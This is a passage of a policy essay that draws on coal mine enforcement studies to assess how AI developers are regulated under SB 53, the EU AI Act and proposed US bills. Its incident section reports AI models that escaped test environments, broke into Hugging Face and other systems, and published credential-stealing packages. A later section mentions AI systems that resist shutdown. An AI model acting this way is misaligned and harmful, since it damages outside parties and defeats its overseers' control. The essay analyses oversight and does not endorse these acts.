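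The result on fines is also limited. Fines rose only six months before inspections increased, which gave companies little time to respond to the fines alone. The extra inspections took place under the higher fines, so the two policies may have worked together. Injuries did fall after citations for "flagrant" violations, which carry much larger penalties, so ordinary fines may have stayed small enough for companies to treat them as a routine cost of doing business.

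The 1977 study of American coal mines had similar findings. Together, these studies are good evidence for funding more inspections before raising ordinary fines. They are much weaker evidence for persuasion, because American mine inspectors do far more than advise. Between 2004 and 2009, more than half of their citations required the operator to fix the fault within a day, and if the operator did not, the inspector could order miners out of the area. None of these studies compared inspectors who escalated step by step with inspectors who punished from the start.

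### Prosecution and trust in New South Wales

We can learn little from those statistics about whether punishment damages cooperation. One hard case is the Gretley colliery in New South Wales, where four men died in 1996 when they cut into flooded old workings. The state prosecuted the mining companies and several managers, even though its own Mines Department had supplied plans that showed the old workings in the wrong place.

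The offences were absolute, so prosecutors did not have to show that anyone had intended harm or been careless. By custom, prosecutors also asked the court for half of any fine. In the 2006 Gretley appeal, Justice Marks warned that arbitrary prosecutions would bring the safety laws into disrepute.

Gunningham (2009), in *Regulation and the Role of Trust*, examined the role of trust in regulating the state's mines. A manager who expects a prosecution after any serious accident has good reason to call a lawyer before speaking to an inspector, and other mines may then learn less about what went wrong. This supports Braithwaite's concern about punishment that seems unfair, but it is a poor argument against prosecuting a company that has ignored repeated warnings, since other managers can see why that company was prosecuted.

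Research of this kind shows how people in the industry see prosecution better than it measures prosecution's effect on accidents. The Australian coal industry's research programme also helped pay for it, and coal companies have an interest in the answer. After its reforms, the state went a long time without a mine disaster, which suggests that any loss of trust did not outweigh everything else the state had done.

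### Upper Big Branch and the unused sanction

Ayres and Braithwaite expect an agency to use its strongest sanctions rarely, because companies should comply first. This makes the theory hard to test, since a sanction may go unused when companies fear it, but also when they have stopped believing the agency will use it. The 2010 explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine points to the second possibility.

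The 1977 Act had given inspectors a sanction for mines with a "pattern of violations". Once a mine was on notice, inspectors who found another serious violation had to withdraw miners from the affected area until the company fixed the problem. MSHA first applied this sanction in 2011, a year after the Upper Big Branch explosion. Operators could delay the sanction by contesting citations, because the agency counted only those that had become final. A computer error had also left the mine off the list of those due a warning.

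In 2009 alone, inspectors issued 48 orders withdrawing miners from parts of the mine. But the company could fix each fault and reopen the area, much like the operator in the invented example who reforms and starts again. Inspectors needed a way to respond to the mine's whole record, and although the agency had one, it had never used it.

The criminal law was also weak against senior executives. In 2016 a judge sentenced Massey's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, to a year in prison for conspiring to break mine safety standards. That was the maximum for the offence, a misdemeanour, and it came six years after the explosion. The sentence may make other executives more careful, but a threat that nobody had seen carried out could have little influence on Massey's decisions before 2010.

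### Capture and a place for the miners

Critics can object that Braithwaite's policy gives inspectors a respectable excuse for doing nothing. An inspector who has grown too close to a company can always say that persuasion needs more time, and the Appin case showed how extreme this can become. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that the policy itself creates this danger, because repeated dealings between the same inspectors and the same few companies encourage favours and bribes as well as cooperation. Among the 96 Australian agencies, those that regulated a single industry or recruited many inspectors from it were less likely to prosecute, and mines inspectorates usually do both.

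Agencies often rotate inspectors to prevent corruption, but this also breaks up the long relationships that cooperation needs. Ayres and Braithwaite's alternative is tripartism, which brings in a union or public interest group as a third party. This group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations with the company, and have the same right to prosecute as the regulator. In a mine, an elected union representative would accompany the inspector and attend the meeting at the end of the visit, and could take the company to court if the inspector wrongly let it off.

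A company would then have to win over the miners' representative as well as the inspector. Even if it did, rivals within the union could campaign to replace a representative who had become too friendly with management.

Some evidence counts against tripartism. Scholz compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states and found it less effective where workers were more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that he measured involvement by counting workers' complaints, and that workers may complain more because enforcement is already poor. They also argue that groups excluded from negotiations have more reason to demand punishment every time, since they can only exert influence by complaining. Both replies are plausible, but neither shows that tripartism works.

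Tripartism is hardest to arrange where miners most need it. The Upper Big Branch mine, for example, had no union. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that workers without a union could elect a safety representative, with public money for legal and technical advice, but they accept that tripartism will fail where the weaker side has neither power nor information. A representative who depends on the company for a job and has no union support may find it very hard to challenge an inspector's decision to give the company more time.

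## What the coal mine study offers to regulators of AI developers

### Who has drawn the comparison

No published work appears to apply *To Punish or Persuade* itself to AI developers. Braithwaite's ideas have reached AI policy indirectly, mostly through responsive regulation. In *The AI Regulatory Pyramid*, Lobel (2025) describes tools for governing AI that range from softer and collaborative to harder and adversarial, and argues that regulators should consider them all.

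Saran, Nandi and Patil (2024), in *'Moving Horizons'*, borrow from Braithwaite more directly. They would let AI companies regulate themselves first. If that fails, industry and professional bodies step in, then government agencies, with shutting the system down as the last resort. These steps mostly change who regulates the company rather than what the regulator does, as the enforcement pyramid does, so they offer little to an agency that has taken over a case and needs something milder than a shutdown.

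*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) comes closest to the coal study in subject. Congress first required steamboat inspections in 1838, but local judges chose the inspectors, and each inspector decided what counted as safe. In 1852 at least 70 people died on the *Henry Clay*, which had two lifeboats for about 500 passengers. Congress then set detailed standards but left local officials to enforce them. In 1865 the overloaded *Sultana*, sailing with a badly repaired boiler, exploded and killed more than 1,700 people. Congress did not create a national inspection service until 1871. Lindsey concludes that AI regulation needs technical expertise, central oversight and rules that can adapt.

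None of these writers uses evidence from coal mines, so applying that evidence to AI developers is an inference that neither they nor Braithwaite has made.

### Repeated failures without a record

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal security evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, about 1,200 AI agents were involved and 700 of them took part in the attack. In May, OpenAI agents had flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

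Other companies had similar failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered other companies' systems during tests.

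These cases resemble Braithwaite's disasters because the isolation of a test environment, like the ventilation of a mine, protects everyone at once and can be faulty for some time before anyone is harmed. An inspector could check it in advance. But the cases also share a weakness of his disaster sample, because nobody outside the companies knows how many tests had the same fault and caused no trouble.

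A bigger difference is that it is much less clear that the AI developers broke any rule. Inquiries found serious violations at most of Braithwaite's disaster mines, so enforcing existing rules more firmly had obvious appeal. LawAI thinks prosecutors have a plausible case against the AI developers under the US law against computer intrusion, but courts would first have to settle difficult questions about intent and corporate responsibility.

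California's main law on frontier AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), does not guarantee that the state will learn of such events. According to LawAI, developers must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or loss of control over a model only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Another reporting category covers only incidents that cause 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Under similar rules, a mine operator would have to report an explosion that injured someone, but not the methane buildup that preceded it.

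A regulator cannot escalate enforcement against a company as a repeat offender if it never learned of the earlier offences. The inspectors at Upper Big Branch at least had a long record of violations, though they failed to act on it as a whole. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models, but did not report the RubyGems one. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident may exclude many cyberattacks. The European Commission reads the definition more broadly, but its reading does not bind the courts.

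LawAI recommends that California require reports whenever a model gets around its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not anyone is harmed. It also wants developers to report near misses. In the EU, it suggests protecting companies from sanctions when they report, as aviation regulators do. This fits Ayres and Braithwaite's point that friendly inspectors hear about more hazards. But the reports should stay on a company's record, or it could report the same fault every few months and never face a tougher response.

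The record should also be attached to the company rather than to individual models. SB 53 requires incident reports only for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and the public evidence does not show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach passed that threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models. Mine law already works this way, since an operator cannot avoid inspection by arguing that one tunnel is too small.

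### Inspectors inside the companies

The best-supported lesson from coal mining is probably that regulators should inspect more before raising ordinary fines. American mine inspectors have a right to enter mines, but SB 53 gives regulators no comparable right to enter an AI company and examine its systems.

Three members of Congress have proposed the SAFE AI Act, which is closer to mine inspection. It would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

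Besides running tests, a permanent evaluator could give safety researchers someone to turn to when they cannot persuade management to delay a test, as inspectors did for mine safety directors. This would work only if the evaluator had the power to require the company to act.

Inspection should also be affordable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, which limits both the regulator's costs and the number of firms that must comply. It also notes that these companies know more about their models than outsiders do, and know it earlier, and that some of what their staff know is hard to convey in a report. That is a good reason to have officials on site.

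But having only a handful of companies also makes regulatory capture easier. Lindsey suggests copying the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose resident inspectors have offices at nuclear plants but report to independent regional administrators. The safest coal companies had a similar reporting line for their own safety inspectors.

Evaluators would also need considerable discretion. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, propose that governments begin with broad principles, closely supervise how developers follow them, and write more specific rules as knowledge improves. GovAI's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* defends this kind of supervision only where no other approach would work and the goal matters more than the risk of giving officials discretion. It concludes that supervision of frontier AI developers meets both conditions.

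The coal evidence is less useful for deciding what evaluators should look for. A mine inspector can measure methane and compare the reading with a legal limit, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is. Evaluators could still check simpler things, such as whether a test environment is really cut off from the internet and whether anyone reads the logs.

### The steps between disclosure and a ban

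California and the EU differ greatly in what a regulator can do after finding a problem. The table compares the text of each law with American coal mine enforcement.

| Step | US coal mines | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company discloses its plans | Yes, and officials approve key plans | Yes, without approval | Yes |
| Officials investigate | Regular inspections | No dedicated power | Can demand documents and test the model |
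| Officials order a fault fixed | Yes, with a deadline | No | Can request specific measures |
| Fine | For every violation | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Officials stop the activity | Can order miners out of the affected area | No | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

New York's RAISE Act also relies on disclosure and fines. IAPP's *A View from DC* puts penalties under the state laws at between $1 million and $3 million, which is very little for the companies involved. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year and would lose $100 million in sales by delaying a release for a month to finish its safety tests. A $1 million fine would be one per cent of the sales it kept by not delaying. The largest EU fine would be $600 million, which could change the decision if the company thought the Commission would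 impose it.

The EU has most of the steps in the pyramid, including a milder one at the base, where its AI Office can open a structured dialogue with a company before requesting measures. The Commission has also said that companies that sign its voluntary code of practice will benefit from increased trust, and that it will focus on monitoring whether they follow the code. This closely resembles starting with persuasion, although Braithwaite would have the regulator reward good conduct, and companies that sign have only promised it.

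However, the top step in the EU, withdrawing a model from sale, does nothing if the company was not selling the model. The Act clearly covers models on the European market, but it is less certain whether it covers models used only inside a company. OpenAI said that the internal model mainly behind the Hugging Face breach was never meant for public release.

The US federal government has the opposite problem from California, because it has used severe measures without a settled set of milder ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking the release of frontier models on criteria it had not specified. LawAI describes how the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model, using powers Congress had not designed for AI and giving the company no due process. Even if the danger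 justified the decision, a company cannot learn to comply with a standard that officials will not explain.

Ayres and Braithwaite expected that officials whose only power is drastic would avoid using it, but the Fable case suggests that such officials may instead use it too early.

They may also use it for reasons unrelated to safety. In March 2026 the Department of Defense excluded Anthropic from its supply chain as a security risk, after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to LawAI, a federal judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, but an appeals court upheld the exclusion in a separate case. Braithwaite's critics worried mainly that inspectors would be too lenient with companies. AI regulators also need protection from politicians who want to punish a company over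 something other than safety.

Congress has considered several proposals for intermediate enforcement measures. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes a draft, the Great American AI Act, with third-party audits, civil penalties and injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something). In July, the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft. The SAFE AI Act would combine civil penalties with emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. None of these was law in early December 2026.

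The order that withdraws miners from one part of a mine seems the most worth copying. An equivalent for AI would let an official stop a particular kind of test, or cut a particular model off from the internet, until the developer had fixed the fault. This would cost the company much less than a ban, so officials could use it more often, and companies would have more reason to expect them to use it.

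### Rules that companies write for themselves

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains the thinking behind SB 53. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the supporting evidence, while public bodies check their claims. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around this approach, in which companies adopt and publish safety frameworks.

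In Braithwaite's terms, SB 53 falls between voluntary and enforced self-regulation. A large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a fine, so the framework has some legal force. But the framework does not need the state's approval, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

Recent decisions by AI developers show both the value and the limits of self-regulation. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause was costly, and no law required it. But the company decided for itself when the problem was serious enough to stop and when it was safe to resume.

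Anthropic had gone further by committing in advance to pause under certain conditions, but it dropped its unilateral commitments in February 2026. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that critics later cited this decision against the company. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, so the company was still willing to slow down. Under enforced self-regulation, though, it would have had to explain any weakening of its rules to a regulator and get the regulator's agreement.

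Companies may also influence the rules that replace their own. Lindsey recalls that the largest American meatpackers came to support federal inspection in 1906 after winning concessions, including taxpayer funding for it. In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

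In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose a different way to get expertise without leaving companies to supervise themselves, in which governments would license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.) Competition might produce better inspection methods, but companies would also have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator, so the government would need to be willing to revoke regulators' licences.

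### Hazards that nobody understands yet

Mine inspectors knew that methane explodes and how to dilute it. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that AI regulators are in a different position. She distinguishes risk, where people can estimate the possible outcomes, from uncertainty, where they cannot, and says risk management cannot prevent harms nobody can foresee. AEI's *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors and What Should They Watch* adds that even developers are still learning what their systems can do. This is a serious problem for enforced self-regulation, which depends on the company knowing its own hazards.

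AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024) gives the example of early laws that required a man with a red flag to walk in front of each motor car. Regulators took a remedy for runaway horses and applied it to a machine with different dangers. It removed much of the car's benefit and gave the public a false sense of security. Someone who copied coal mine rules into AI law could easily make the same mistake.

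Howell is right that a list of known hazards will be incomplete, but some of the failures of 2026 were ordinary. Fixing a security test that was accidentally connected to the internet does not require a theory of machine intelligence. Coal regulators also missed hazards, as Aberfan showed, and they learned by investigating what went wrong. In a related case for SB 53, *Trust but Verify* argues that the law should first produce better evidence, because acting too early may lock in bad policies and waiting may leave society exposed.

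Howell prefers insurance that deals with the consequences of harm. This could help with moderate losses, but an insurer also has to estimate how likely a loss is and how large it might be. If the uncertainty is as deep as she says, insurers will struggle to set a price. They also cannot compensate anyone for a catastrophe that destroys the means of paying.

### When the first failure could be the last

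After a coal mine disaster, inspectors and other mines can still learn from what went wrong. Some AI researchers fear a failure that people could not reverse, such as losing control of a system that can copy itself and resist being shut down. If they are right, starting with persuasion would be reckless. Scholz's repeated game would not justify it either, because tit-for-tat needs a next round in which to respond.

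*The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits* argues that no developer should release a frontier model until an independent body finds that it meets a binding standard, because lighter regulation lets companies lower the standard under competitive pressure.

This objection is convincing against waiting for harm and then sending a warning letter, but it counts equally against relying on punishment, which also comes after the harm. Coal mine law never depended on either alone. It also used approved plans and withdrawal orders, so an inspector can stop dangerous work at once and still be lenient about the penalty. Officials regulating AI should likewise base the speed of their intervention on the severity of the hazard and the harshness of any punishment on the company's conduct.

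This answer has two difficulties. Officials have to notice the danger in time, which may be much harder with an AI model than with methane in a mine. Checks before release also come too late for some hazards. The Hugging Face breach, for example, happened during testing and mainly involved an internal model. Approval would have to cover risky training and tests as well as public release.

### Workers, outsiders and foreign competitors

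Miners and their unions had a strong reason to report hazards, because unfixed hazards could kill miners. AI developers' employees share any risk to the whole population, but the more immediate victims are often outsiders, such as Hugging Face or RubyGems users. Employees may also own shares in the company, so they could lose money from a delay.

The Great American AI Act draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, which helps employees who already want to speak, but it would not give anyone the standing of a miners' representative. SB 53 also does not give outsiders the access that tripartism requires. The public gets only an annual summary of incident reports, and LawAI notes that the state may not share reports with other developers exposed to the same failure.

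Independent evaluators could do part of this work. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed a provision that would have them test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the House version has no such provision and that the two chambers must agree by 5 January. Evaluators would bring expertise, but they would not face the danger as miners did, and those paid by the company might hesitate to criticise it.

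Competition between countries may be the hardest objection to answer. A mining company cannot move a coal seam abroad to avoid inspectors, but AI companies can move some of their work, and foreign rivals can sell into the same market. According to the Hoover Institution, the Trump administration rescinded an earlier executive order on AI in 2025 and adopted a "light touch" that prioritized innovation and American competitiveness. A government that fears falling behind other countries will hesitate to close its own leading AI company, and the company knows this, so the threat of closure at the top of the enforcement pyramid becomes a much weaker deterrent.

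Regulators of a large market can make it harder for developers to avoid rules by moving abroad. The EU AI Act applies to models sold in the EU wherever their developers are based, so a company that leaves Europe must still follow the rules unless it also gives up its European customers. The Act also lets EU regulators share incident information with their American counterparts. But market access gives regulators little power over a foreign developer that does not need their customers, or over a model that a company uses only for its own research.
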